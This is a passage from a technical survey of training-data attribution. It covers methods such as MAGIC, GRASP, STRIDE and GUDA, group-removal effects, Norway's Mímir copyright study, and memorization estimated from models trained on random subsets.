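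The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 overstates how much better MAGIC calculates, because TRAK and EK-FAC were tested on a specific training run that they don't follow. Some of the gap therefore comes from the mismatch between what they estimate and what the test measured. Still, a researcher can average MAGIC's predictions over several random seeds to estimate the average effect, but can't recover a prediction for one run from an average over runs.

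A derivative can also fail to predict the effect of removing the unusual examples that matter most. In the two-parameter model, gradient descent from zero converges to (1, 2) for every positive weight on the second example, but to (1, 0) when the weight is zero. The exact derivative at full weight is therefore 0, although retraining from the same starting point without the example gives a change of −2. A test that removes a random 1 percent of a large data set probably deletes few examples that are the sole source of something, so a high score on it is weak evidence about such examples.

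MAGIC has practical limits too. The training procedure must be *smooth*, meaning that small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the derivative. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of the data in those steps. Each query also needs its own backward pass, which takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. This is less compute than TRAK or EK-FAC needs for one query, but much more for a thousand.

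Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by combining queries. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can compute a weighted sum of many queries' influence scores. Their methods run a limited number of these passes, then estimate each query's scores from the part of them that the combinations capture. MAGE chooses combinations that recover the full table of scores with the smallest total error, while SPELL gives every query equal importance.

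The choice makes a large difference. With 100 backward passes for 500 CIFAR-10 queries, MAGE's table of scores had a relative error of 0.16, and SPELL's had one of 0.78. But SPELL predicted the retrained models better, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.45 against MAGE's 0.34, because MAGE concentrates on the queries with the largest scores. With a pass for every query, MAGIC scored 0.91 in the same test. On a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, SPELL scored 0.55 with 100 passes, and MAGIC scored 0.995 with 500. In both tests, SPELL scored about half as high as MAGIC with a fifth as many passes.

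### Errors along the trajectory

Following the training run helps only if the formula matches the optimizer. Most earlier methods of this kind assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares and uses them to set each parameter's step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW. They defined an example's true effect as the result of leaving it out of one training step and repeating the rest of the run unchanged. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true effects.

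| Model | Learning rate | Gradient-descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron on digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Multilayer perceptron on digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

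The AdamW formula was better in every setting, but it was still poor at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from linearization, which adds some error at each step and adds more when the learning rate is higher. Estimates for examples used near the end of training were almost perfect at every learning rate tested on the digit models, while those for examples used near the beginning accumulated error over hundreds of later steps. These results seem at odds with MAGIC's scores of over 0.95. MAGIC requires smooth training procedures, which may account for some of the difference, but Deng and colleagues didn't test MAGIC.

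The same trade-off affects data selection, where the imagined run can be as short as we like. Deng and colleagues chose training examples by their estimated effect on validation loss a fixed number of steps ahead. For a digit classifier, the best number of steps among those tested was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effects, but the estimate stays accurate that far ahead only if the learning rate is low.

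### The distribution over training runs

Fixing the random choices gives one possible outcome, and averaging over them gives one summary of all the outcomes. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, a NeurIPS paper, treat the whole distribution as the object of interest. Training on a data set amounts to drawing one model from a distribution that the data set determines, and removing an example changes that distribution. Let $X$ be the behavior measure for a model trained on all the data and $Y$ the measure for a model trained without the example. They offer three ways to compare the two:

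$$\mathbb E(X)-\mathbb E(Y),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(Y)-\operatorname{Var}(X),\qquad \mathcal W_2(X,Y).$$

The last is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

These measures differ in the two-parameter model if the initial $\theta_2$ is random, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With both training examples, every run ends with a prediction of 2 for the query (0, 1). Without the second example, $\theta_2$ stays at its initial value, so the predictions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The mean influence is 2, the increase in variance is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is $\sqrt5$, about 2.2. If the initial values had a mean of 2 instead, the mean influence would be zero, even though removing the second example would still make the predictions vary between runs.

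Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem. Removing one point moved the average prediction most. Removing a different point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary sharply from run to run. They also used unrolled differentiation to identify training images of handwritten digits whose removal would change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed these effects.

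Their theory also gives influence functions a new justification. Under certain assumptions, but without requiring a convex loss, influence functions approximate the distribution that unrolled differentiation reaches after long training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore call them "secretly distributional". The result connects two derivatives, but removing an example completely can have an effect that differs from both. In the two-parameter model, both derivatives are zero in every run, while removing the second example leaves $\theta_2$ at its initial value.

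The approaches differ in where the imagined run begins and in what they hold constant while the data change:

| Approach | Starting point | Held fixed | Averaged or left to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Initial parameters | Training procedure | Initialization and data order, unless the tester fixes them |
| Influence function | Final parameters | Gradients and curvature at those parameters | Nothing |
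| PBRF | Final parameters | Training-data outputs and parameters, through penalties | Nothing |
| Further training | Final parameters | Amount and method of further training | Data order, averaged |
| SOURCE | Initial parameters | Initialization, and average curvature within each segment | Data order, averaged |
| MAGIC | Initial parameters | Initialization, data order and all other random choices | Nothing |
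| Distributional attribution | Random initial parameters | Training procedure | Initialization and data order, kept as a distribution |

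## Removing groups, sources and whole domains

The *leave-group-out effect* of a set of training examples is the change in the behavior measure when we remove the whole set and retrain. For a group $G$ in the training data $\mathcal D$, it is

$$\Delta(G)=\mathbb E\big[B(q;\theta_{\mathcal D\setminus G})-B(q;\theta_{\mathcal D})\big],$$

where $\theta_{\mathcal D\setminus G}$ are the parameters after training on everything outside the group. The group might be all the photographs of one class, a publisher's archive or every newspaper in the data. Its effect usually differs from the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects.

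### Why the effects do not add up

The numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12 have a mean of 6. Removing the 6 leaves the mean unchanged, removing the 12 lowers it to 4, and removing both lowers it to 3. The group effect is therefore −3, while the separate effects are 0 and −2. Removing only the 6 has no effect because it equals the mean of the four numbers. Once the 12 is gone, the 6 is above the new mean of 4, so removing it lowers the mean.

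For a mean, we can correct the sum exactly. If we remove $m$ of $n$ numbers $z_i$ with mean $\bar z$, then

$$\Delta(G)=\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\in G}(\bar z-z_i)=\frac{n-1}{n-m}\sum_{i\in G}\Delta(\{i\}).$$

The factor is 3/2 for two numbers out of four. It depends only on the size of the group, so adding up leave-one-out effects ranks groups of the same size correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the sizes differ. The sum is −1.33 for the 4 and the 12 together and −2 for the 12 alone, but both removals lower the mean by 2.

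No such factor helps when examples duplicate one another. Suppose three documents state the same fact, and a model learns the fact if its training data contain at least one of them. Let the behavior measure be the model's error on a question about the fact, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

| Documents removed | Actual change in error | Sum of leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|
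| Any one | 0 | 0 |
| Any two | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

The sum of the leave-one-out effects can also be larger than the group effect. Suppose that one document names the town where a chemist was born, another names the country the town is in, and the model needs both to identify her country of birth. Removing either document raises the error from 0 to 1, and so does removing both. The leave-one-out effects add up to 2, but the group effect is 1.

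A method that predicts a group's effect by adding its members' scores assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the data. Accounting for interactions between pairs of examples relaxes this assumption but may not be enough. In the three-document case, the effect of removing any two documents is exactly the sum of their separate effects, and the sum is wrong only when all three are removed.

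### When a sum still ranks groups correctly

The leverage formula for linear regression extends to groups. Let $X_G$ hold the group's inputs and $e_G$ its residuals. Then

$$\hat\theta_{-G}-\hat\theta=-(X^\top X)^{-1}X_G^\top(I-H_G)^{-1}e_G,\qquad H_G=X_G(X^\top X)^{-1}X_G^\top .$$

The diagonal of $H_G$ contains the examples' leverages. Each off-diagonal entry is how much one example's prediction would rise if another example's target rose by 1. The influence function omits $H_G$, and correcting each example for its own leverage keeps only the diagonal.

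If $m$ examples share the same input and each has leverage $h$, the exact effect of removing them all is $1/(1-mh)$ times the influence-function estimate. With three such examples, each with leverage 0.3, the estimate is 70 percent of the exact effect for removing one and 10 percent for removing all three.

Researchers knew before the recent work on language models that these errors could be large and still have little effect on a ranking. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared predicted and actual effects for many types of groups in real-world data sets. The two correlated surprisingly well, even where the absolute and relative errors were large. The paper's theoretical analysis found that this correlation arises only under certain conditions.

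Rubinstein and Hopkins's explanation for good rankings applies here. If every estimate is off by the same factor, the order stays the same. Near-duplicates can change the order because they make that factor larger for some groups than for others.

### Adding a penalty for overlap

Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, predict the effect of training on a whole subset by adding a term for overlap between examples. They start from a bound on a single training step. Let $u_i$ be the direction in which example $i$ moves the parameters, $\eta$ the step size and $L$ the loss on the target task. If $\beta$ limits how sharply $L$ can curve, a combined step on subset $S$ lowers the loss by at least

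$$\eta\sum_{i\in S}\langle\nabla L,u_i\rangle-\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\Big\|\sum_{i\in S}u_i\Big\|^2 .$$

The left-hand term is a sum of individual scores. Expanding the square on the right gives a product $\langle u_i,u_j\rangle$ for every pair of examples. When two examples push the parameters in the same direction, their product raises the penalty, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values. The product lowers the penalty when they push in opposite directions.

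A quadratic penalty only approximates diminishing returns. In the three-document case, the model's accuracy is 0 with no copies of the fact and 1 with one or more. The curve $1.5r-0.5r^2$, where $r$ is the number of copies, matches this for $r=0$, 1 and 2, but it gives 0 for $r=3$, where the true accuracy is 1.

In practice, Min and colleagues replace the update directions with short numerical summaries of the model's final-layer activations and prediction errors. They also fit the weight of each part of the formula on development tasks, since they can't calculate $\beta$. They tested the result by retraining a language model with 50 million parameters on subsets sampled from a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

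| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.118 |
| TracIn | 0.174 |
| GRASP, individual scores only | 0.086 |
| GRASP, individual scores and each example's own penalty | 0.187 |
| GRASP, overlaps shuffled among pairs | 0.237 |
| GRASP, complete | 0.360 |

The shuffled version keeps the real overlap values but assigns them to the wrong pairs of documents. It still did much better than the individual scores. Assigning the overlaps to the right pairs accounts for 0.123 of the total gain of 0.274, so less than half of the gain comes from identifying which documents repeat each other.

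The advantage also depended on how much data the researchers removed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the complete predictor had a correlation of 0.516 when the subsets kept 20 percent of the data, compared with −0.292 for the individual scores. When the subsets kept 99 percent, both correlations were 0.210. This fits the theory, since few overlapping examples are removed together when the removal is very small. The fitted weights transferred only partly between tasks. On logical reasoning, the correlation was 0.470 with weights fitted to that task and 0.298 with weights fitted to SciQ.

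### Recovering individual scores from subsets

A method can measure the effects of whole subsets and still assume that effects add up. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) places each training example in several randomly chosen subsets. For each subset, it trains a *steering operator*, a small addition to the finished model that shifts its outputs. The operator improves the model's predictions on that subset's documents and leaves its predictions on other documents about the same. *STRIDE* then applies each operator to a query and records how much it lowers the loss.

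A laboratory can find a few infected people among many by testing pooled samples, and the next calculation uses the same idea. Let $y_k$ be the response to operator $k$, and let $M_{ki}$ be 1 if example $i$ belongs to subset $k$ and 0 otherwise. The individual scores $w$ are the solution of

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\|y-Mw\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i| .$$

The largest setting has 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million examples, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit the responses. The second term favors solutions where most scores are zero, on the assumption that only a few examples matter to any one query.

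Actual removal effects would not fit this model in the three-document case, because the scores of any one or two copies would have to add up to 0 and the scores of all three would have to add up to 1. Dagli and colleagues also train the operators to give responses that individual scores can reproduce, which builds the additive assumption into the measurements. They describe the operators as fitted to the effects of retraining, but the training objective uses no retrained models. They acknowledge that additivity may fail where a model has memorized its data.

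STRIDE's scores were tested against retrained models. Its linear datamodeling score ranged from 0.158 to 0.179 across four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. AirRep, the strongest earlier method, scored 0.141 to 0.159 on the three smaller models and would have taken about 116 hours on the largest, compared with 10 hours for STRIDE. STRIDE is therefore faster and predicts slightly better, but a rank correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the models' ranks.

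These correlations aren't directly comparable with GRASP's, which are for average performance on a whole benchmark, because averaging over questions removes noise. On SciQ, GRASP's correlation was 0.42 for the benchmark but averaged only 0.22 over individual test items.

### Random subsets and chosen groups

The linear datamodeling score tests predictions on random subsets of the training data, but people usually want to know the effect of removing a particular group. If a publisher's archive makes up 1 percent of the data, removing a random 1 percent of the data removes only about 1 percent of the archive. None of the retrained models in the test will resemble a model trained without the publisher's archive.

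Random removal also rarely takes out every copy of a fact. Suppose a tester trains 500 models, leaving out each document with the same probability.

| Share of documents removed | Chance that all three copies are missing | Expected number of such models |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 in 8 | 62.5 |

When the tester removes 1 percent of the training data, a method can give all three copies a score of zero without losing accuracy in the test. When the tester removes half, the best-fitting additive scores are 0.25 each. These scores are too high for removing one copy, which has no effect, and their total of 0.75 is too low for removing all three.

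The score can also hide errors in the size of predicted effects, because the subsets in the test all contain the same fraction of the data. For the mean of a large data set, summing leave-one-out effects would rank random halves perfectly but predict only half of each actual change. A user comparing a large publisher with a small one needs the sizes to be right as well as the order.

### Scoring a subset by the uncertainty it removes

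For a chosen group, the direct test is to remove the group and retrain, as Dai and colleagues did in their grammar experiments. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, used tests of this kind on subsets selected by a different sort of score. They measure how much more uncertain the output $f_q$ for a query would be without a subset $S$:

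$$\text{information loss}(S)=H(f_q\mid\mathcal D\setminus S)-H(f_q\mid\mathcal D)=\frac12\log\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_q\mid\mathcal D\setminus S)}{\operatorname{Var}(f_q\mid\mathcal D)} .$$

Here $H$ is the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, and the second equality holds when the uncertainty follows a bell curve. A trained network gives a single output with no variance, so Tailor and colleagues replace it with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty about a query falls as training examples with similar gradients are added.

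The score accounts for duplicates. Suppose that $f_q$ has variance 1 before training and that each of three documents provides a measurement of it with noise variance 0.1. After $m$ documents the variance is $1/(1+10m)$. The information loss is 0.19 from removing one document, 0.52 from removing two and 1.72 from removing all three. The group's score is about three times the sum of the individual scores.

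The variance in this model depends on the inputs, not the training labels, so the score, like feature similarity, can't identify a wrong label. It also doesn't show whether an example supports or opposes the prediction, but it is suited to finding which data made an output certain.

Tailor and colleagues also define an *information gain*, the fall in uncertainty when the model trains on $S$ alone. In the example, training on one document alone gives a gain of 1.20 out of a possible 1.72, although removing one from the full set loses only 0.19. Both scores require a search over subsets, so they build each subset one example at a time, adding whichever example most improves the score.

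In one experiment, researchers removed the training examples that each method selected for a correctly classified test item, then retrained from scratch to see whether the prediction became wrong. The methods could select only examples from the item's own class. On small images of clothing, removing the subsets selected by information loss or gain caused more errors than removing those selected by any earlier method. On CIFAR-10, TRAK was almost as good. On a text classification task, influence functions with EK-FAC did better when the subsets were small.

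The backdoor experiment shows a larger difference but is weaker evidence for scoring subsets jointly. It added a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 50 from each class, and changed their labels. Information loss found all 50 relevant images in its top 50, while EK-FAC found 6 percent and TRAK found 1 percent, no better than chance. But plain feature similarity, which scores each image separately, found 98.5 percent. The poisoned images share a distinctive pattern, which a method can detect without accounting for overlap.

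The advantage was clearest in selecting a small training set. Tailor and colleagues used each method to choose 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then trained a new model on each selection.

| Method of selection | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Information gain | 35.3% |
| Random | 30.8% |
| EK-FAC influence | 23.2% |
| TRAK | 15.7% |

The additive methods did worse than random selection partly because they chose too many images from some classes. Requiring equal numbers from each class improved them substantially, but they still did worse than information gain. Information loss also did much worse than information gain here, as we would expect, because a new model can learn a great deal from an image even if the full data set contains many others like it.

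### What counts as a source

Removing a whole source requires deciding which documents belong to it. Suppose a newspaper wrote all three documents that state a fact, but one of them appears only as a reprint on another website. Removing the newspaper's web domain has no effect on the model's answer, because the reprint remains. Removing everything the newspaper wrote, wherever it appears, raises the error from 0 to 1. A publisher whose articles are widely reprinted may therefore seem important only when documents are grouped by who wrote them rather than by web address.

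As with a single example, the effect also depends on what replaces the removed data. If we replace the 6 and the 12 with two numbers that have the same average, such as 8 and 10, the mean of the four stays at 6. Removing the group therefore has an effect of −3 when nothing replaces it and 0 when a close substitute does. After removing text from a language model's training data, a developer could train for fewer steps, repeat the remaining text or add new text. Min and colleagues hold the amount of computation fixed across subsets.

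A large group may have a large effect simply because it contains many documents. Dividing the effect by the number of documents makes groups easier to compare, but the result is an average and doesn't predict the effect of removing any particular document.

### Norwegian models with and without copyrighted text

Norway's Mímir project measured group effects of this kind to inform public policy. On December 8, 2023, the Ministry of Culture and Equality gave the National Library of Norway an assignment on the use of copyrighted material in Norwegian language models, according to *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content* by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The library worked with NTNU and the University of Oslo. The partners had six months, until July 1, 2024, to build the data sets, train the models and create benchmarks for them, according to the library's *The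 Mimir Project Technical Report* (2025).

The Mímir project's partners compared models trained with and without copyright-protected material such as Norwegian newspapers and books. The project's research paper, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, reports that adding books and newspapers tended to improve performance across diverse tasks, while adding fiction seemed to worsen it. In *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material*, Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet) concludes that models were better when their training data included protected Norwegian material.

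The result for fiction shows how much a group's measured effect depends on how the group is defined. Novelists and textbook authors both belong to the group "books", which has a positive effect, but novelists also belong to the group "fiction", which seems to have a negative one. Neither effect measures what an individual author contributed. The result also depends on which behavior is measured, since a set of tasks with little storytelling would give fiction few chances to help.

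Mímir's comparisons come closer than an influence score to measuring how much a source helps a model, because the partners trained actual models on different data. But each comparison applies only to particular mixtures. If a model can learn much of the same Norwegian from newspapers and books, adding newspapers will help less when the books are already there. And when added text also lengthens training, part of any improvement may come from the extra training.

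Kopinor, a Norwegian rights organization, has since negotiated a licensing agreement on behalf of the country's media businesses. Its *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026) cites Mímir as having established the "substantial value" of such material as training data. According to Kopinor's page *National Library*, the agreement lets developers of Norwegian and Sámi language models use newspaper content more than one year old and pays the rightsholders for it. Older newspaper content is only part of all protected material, so its effect could be quite different. Data valuation addresses the separate problem of dividing a joint effect among the rightsholders.

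### Approximating group removal by unlearning

Training a separate model without each source soon takes a lot of compute as the number of sources grows. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *machine unlearning*, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if some data had been missing from its training. Developers usually do this to delete data, but *GUDA* uses the adjusted model only to estimate the counterfactual one.

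Murata and colleagues study *diffusion models*, which generate images by learning to remove noise. For a generated image $x$, they define the influence of group $G$ as

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\theta_{\mathcal D})-\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\theta_{\mathcal D\setminus G}),$$

where the ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives the image. The actual model comes first in this difference, so a positive value means that the group made the image more probable. To estimate the second term, they briefly train the full model further with two aims. One part of the loss keeps its outputs on the remaining images close to their earlier values. The other redirects its outputs on the group toward what the remaining images would suggest.

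Two experiments checked the estimates against models retrained without each group. One covered the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the other covered 16 artistic styles.

| | CIFAR-10 classes | Artistic styles |
|---|---|---|
| Same top group as retraining, GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| Same top group as retraining, image similarity | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| Same top group by chance | 10% | 6% |
| Rank correlation over all groups, GUDA | 0.265 | 0.239 |
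| Total time, GUDA | 2 h 2 min | 8 h 54 min |
| Total time, retraining | 207 h 47 min | 46 h 8 min |

GUDA often identifies the most influential group, but its low rank correlations mean that it is an unreliable guide to the order of the others. It could help someone find the main source of an image, but would be a poor basis for dividing a payment among all the sources.

The CIFAR-10 experiment only slightly supports the view that groups need their own attribution method. Adding up individual scores from DAS, an attribution method for diffusion models, identified the top class 71.6 percent of the time, almost as often as GUDA. The main difference was that DAS was slower, taking more than 35 hours. The choice of unlearning procedure mattered more, as agreement fell from 72.7 to 61.9 percent when Murata and colleagues used a different one.

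The two experiments also define "retraining" differently. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the comparison models from scratch. For the artistic styles, they fine-tuned every model from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an existing image generator, and left the style out of the fine-tuning data only. If Stable Diffusion had already learned a style from its original training images, the comparison models would retain some of it. The measured effect would then be smaller than the effect of removing the style from both the original training images and the fine-tuning data.

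## Attribution as a causal effect of the dataset

Statisticians describe a causal effect as a difference between *potential outcomes*, the results that would follow from each possible treatment. A patient in a drug trial has one potential outcome with the drug and another without it, and the drug's effect on that patient is the difference. For training data, the treatment is the choice of a data set $S$, and the outcome is the behavior measure after training on it:

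$$Y(S)=B(q;\theta_S).$$

If $S$ doesn't already contain example $i$, the effect of adding it is

$$\tau_i(S)=Y(S\cup\{i\})-Y(S).$$

An example that raises the measure has a positive effect here, whereas the effect of removing it is negative.

We can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but we can retrain a model on different data. Training data raise another difficulty, because the effect of one example can depend on which others are present. Most analyses of drug trials assume *no interference*, which means that one patient's outcome doesn't depend on who else took the drug. This is reasonable for a headache pill but not for a vaccine, which does less for a person whose neighbors are already immune. Similarly, adding one of three documents that state the same fact raises the model's accuracy on that fact from 0 to 1 only if the other two are missing.

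Any one of $n$ training examples can be combined with $2^{n-1}$ different subsets of the others, and its effect can differ for each subset. We therefore have to choose a subset before "the effect of this document" is a single number.

### Which companions and which run

We also have to decide how to treat the randomness of training. Suppose only one document states a fact, and the model remembers the fact only if the document appears in the second half of training. The document's effect on accuracy is 1 in a run that used it late and 0 in a run that used it early. The average over random orders is 1/2, which isn't the effect in any run.

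| Companions | Training randomness | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All the other examples | One fixed run | Would this particular model have been different without the example? |
| All the other examples | Averaged over runs | Would models trained on this data set usually be different without it? |
| Random subsets of the others | Averaged over runs | How much does the example change models trained on smaller samples of the data? |

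Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) object in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that an average over training runs describes a model architecture rather than a specific model. MAGIC avoids this problem by fixing every random choice. But for a single example in a large data set, the average is much easier to estimate, and most of the experimental evidence concerns averages over random subsets.

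### Random subsets as an experiment

We can train a model on every pair from the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, where the model is again the mean. The six models have values of 3, 4, 7, 5, 8 and 9. The three that include the 12 average 8 and the three that don't average 4, so the estimated effect of the 12 is 4. The same six models also give the effects of the other numbers:

| Number | Average with it | Average without it | Effect in random pairs | Effect in the full set |
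|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.67 | 7.33 | −2.67 | −1.33 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 6.67 | −1.33 | −0.67 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | +4 | +2 |

Every effect is twice as large in the pairs as in the full set, because each number makes up half of the data instead of a quarter. Both columns are correct, but one gives a number's effect within a pair and the other gives its effect within the full set.

The method works for the same reason as a randomized trial. If a coin toss decides whether each example enters a subset, the toss for example $i$ carries no information about the other examples. The models trained with $i$ and those trained without it therefore have the same mixture of companions on average, and

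$$\mathbb E[Y(S)\mid i\in S]-\mathbb E[Y(S)\mid i\notin S]=\mathbb E\big[\tau_i(S\setminus\{i\})\big].$$

Interference doesn't bias this estimate, but it means that the result is an average over companions and depends on subset size. When all subsets have the same size, as with the pairs, the models trained without the 12 have another number in its place, so strictly speaking the comparison is with a replacement. This doesn't change the average for the mean, and it matters little when a subset contains thousands of examples.

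### Memorized images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used random subsets to study how image classifiers memorize labels. They define the memorization of a labeled image $(x_i,y_i)$ as its effect on the probability that the model labels that same image correctly:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[h_{\mathcal D}(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr[h_{\mathcal D\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $h_{\mathcal D}$ is a model trained on $\mathcal D$ and the probability is over random training runs. A typical photograph of a bee scores about 0, because the model can recognize it from the other bees. A mislabeled photograph can score close to 1, because nothing else in the data would lead the model to that label. An image's *influence* on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image instead.

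Removing images one at a time from a set of 50,000 would take millions of training runs to bring the standard deviation of each estimate below 0.1. With random subsets, the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of images. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Their error bound implies a typical error of at most about 0.035 with 4,000 models and 0.05 with 2,000.

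The researchers trained each model on a random 70 percent of the data. Larger subsets would have given estimates closer to the effect in the full dataset, but would have left fewer models trained without any given image. The researchers then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

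| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of these test images depended strongly on a single training image, usually one that looked very similar. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. Feldman and Zhang see these pairs as evidence for Feldman's earlier theory that a classifier must memorize rare examples to do well on rare test cases.

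They also checked whether the estimates held for the full data set. For CIFAR-100, they removed all the training images in the pairs and trained 100 new models. Accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent, and these images accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point fall in overall accuracy.

To save time, Feldman and Zhang tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100, freezing everything except its last layer, and retraining only that layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with memorization scores of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 from full retraining. They conclude that most memorization happens in the earlier layers. Every image had already shaped the frozen layers of the models that were supposed to be trained without it, so in causal terms the comparison had no untreated group.

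### Memorized documents

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, made the same comparison for text. They measured the share of tokens in a document that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. A document's *counterfactual memorization* is the average share for models whose training subset includes the document minus the average for models whose subset does not. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses this definition.

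"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" reports training 400 models on each of three collections (news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia). Each collection had about 2.1 million documents, and each model was trained on a random 25 percent of them. Random variation between runs is much larger than one document's effect, so training a single pair of models that differ in one document would not have worked. With many models the noise averages out, and rankings from separate groups of 96 models already agreed closely.

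The highest scores went mostly to unusual text, such as tables, documents in several languages and passages in capital letters. One news release in capitals scored 0.65. A templated article about stock options, with near-copies elsewhere in the data, scored 0.04. The hardest documents also had low scores, because even the models trained on them couldn't predict them. A low score can therefore mean either that the model could predict the text without training on it or that it never learned the text.

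The same models can be used to measure how each training document affects other documents. The largest influence among the published examples, 0.378, was between two articles with identical text. When two websites reported the same recall of turkey meat in different words, the influence was 0.036. Zhang and colleagues found that documents built from a common template had little influence on one another because many similar documents shared the effect.

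The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to commercial models. The models tested had only 112 million parameters and were trained for 60 passes over their data, although they began to overfit after about five. Developers of large language models often train on most of their text only once.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fitted a regression to the retrained models instead of comparing two averages. For a given query, a linear *datamodel* predicts the behavior measure from a list of which examples were in the training subset:

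$$Y(S)\approx\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i .$$

If examples enter the subsets independently and there are enough models, ordinary least squares gives each example a coefficient $\theta_i$ equal to that example's average effect. Ilyas and colleagues added a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, as STRIDE does. A regression fit to 300,000 models without the penalty predicted less accurately than one fit to 10,000 models with it.

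The researchers trained 300,000 small CIFAR-10 networks on random halves of the data, 600,000 on random three-quarters, 750,000 on random fifths and 1.5 million on random tenths. This was possible only because they could train each network in 17 seconds. They measured the hard margin instead of whether each answer was right, because least squares is better suited to a continuous quantity. For new random halves, the predicted margins correlated above 0.99 with the actual margins when these were averaged over 100 models per subset.

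To test chosen removals as well as random ones, Ilyas and colleagues used several methods to select groups of 10 to 1,280 training images for each test image, removed each group from the full data, and retrained. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images. These correlations don't show whether the predicted effects were the right size.

They also used the coefficients to look for a small set of training images whose removal would make the model misclassify a particular test image. For about half of 300 test images, removing at most 250 of the 50,000 training images was enough. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best earlier method needed more than 600 to reach the same share. Retraining confirmed the misclassification for over 90 percent of the 300. When they changed labels instead of removing images,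 35 wrong labels were enough for half of the test set.

### How the size of the subsets changes the answer

The three studies used different shares of the data, which would give the same documents different scores. Suppose that each of the three documents that state one fact enters a subset independently with probability $a$. A copy matters only when the other two are missing, so its average effect and its regression coefficient both equal the probability of that, $(1-a)^2$.

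| Share of data in each subset | Study that used this share | Coefficient of each copy | Predicted effect of all three | Actual effect of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Zhang and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.69 | 1 |
| 50% | Ilyas and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 70% | Feldman and Zhang | 0.09 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 90% | None of the three | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 |

Small subsets show what a document can contribute when few others repeat it. Larger subsets are closer to the real data set but make the three copies look unimportant as a group. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar trade-off in practice, with each subset size doing better on some kinds of removal and worse on others.

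### Estimating memorization within one training run

Lesci and colleagues avoid retraining by using saved checkpoints from a single training run. Their comparison group is texts that the model hasn't yet trained on or never trains on.

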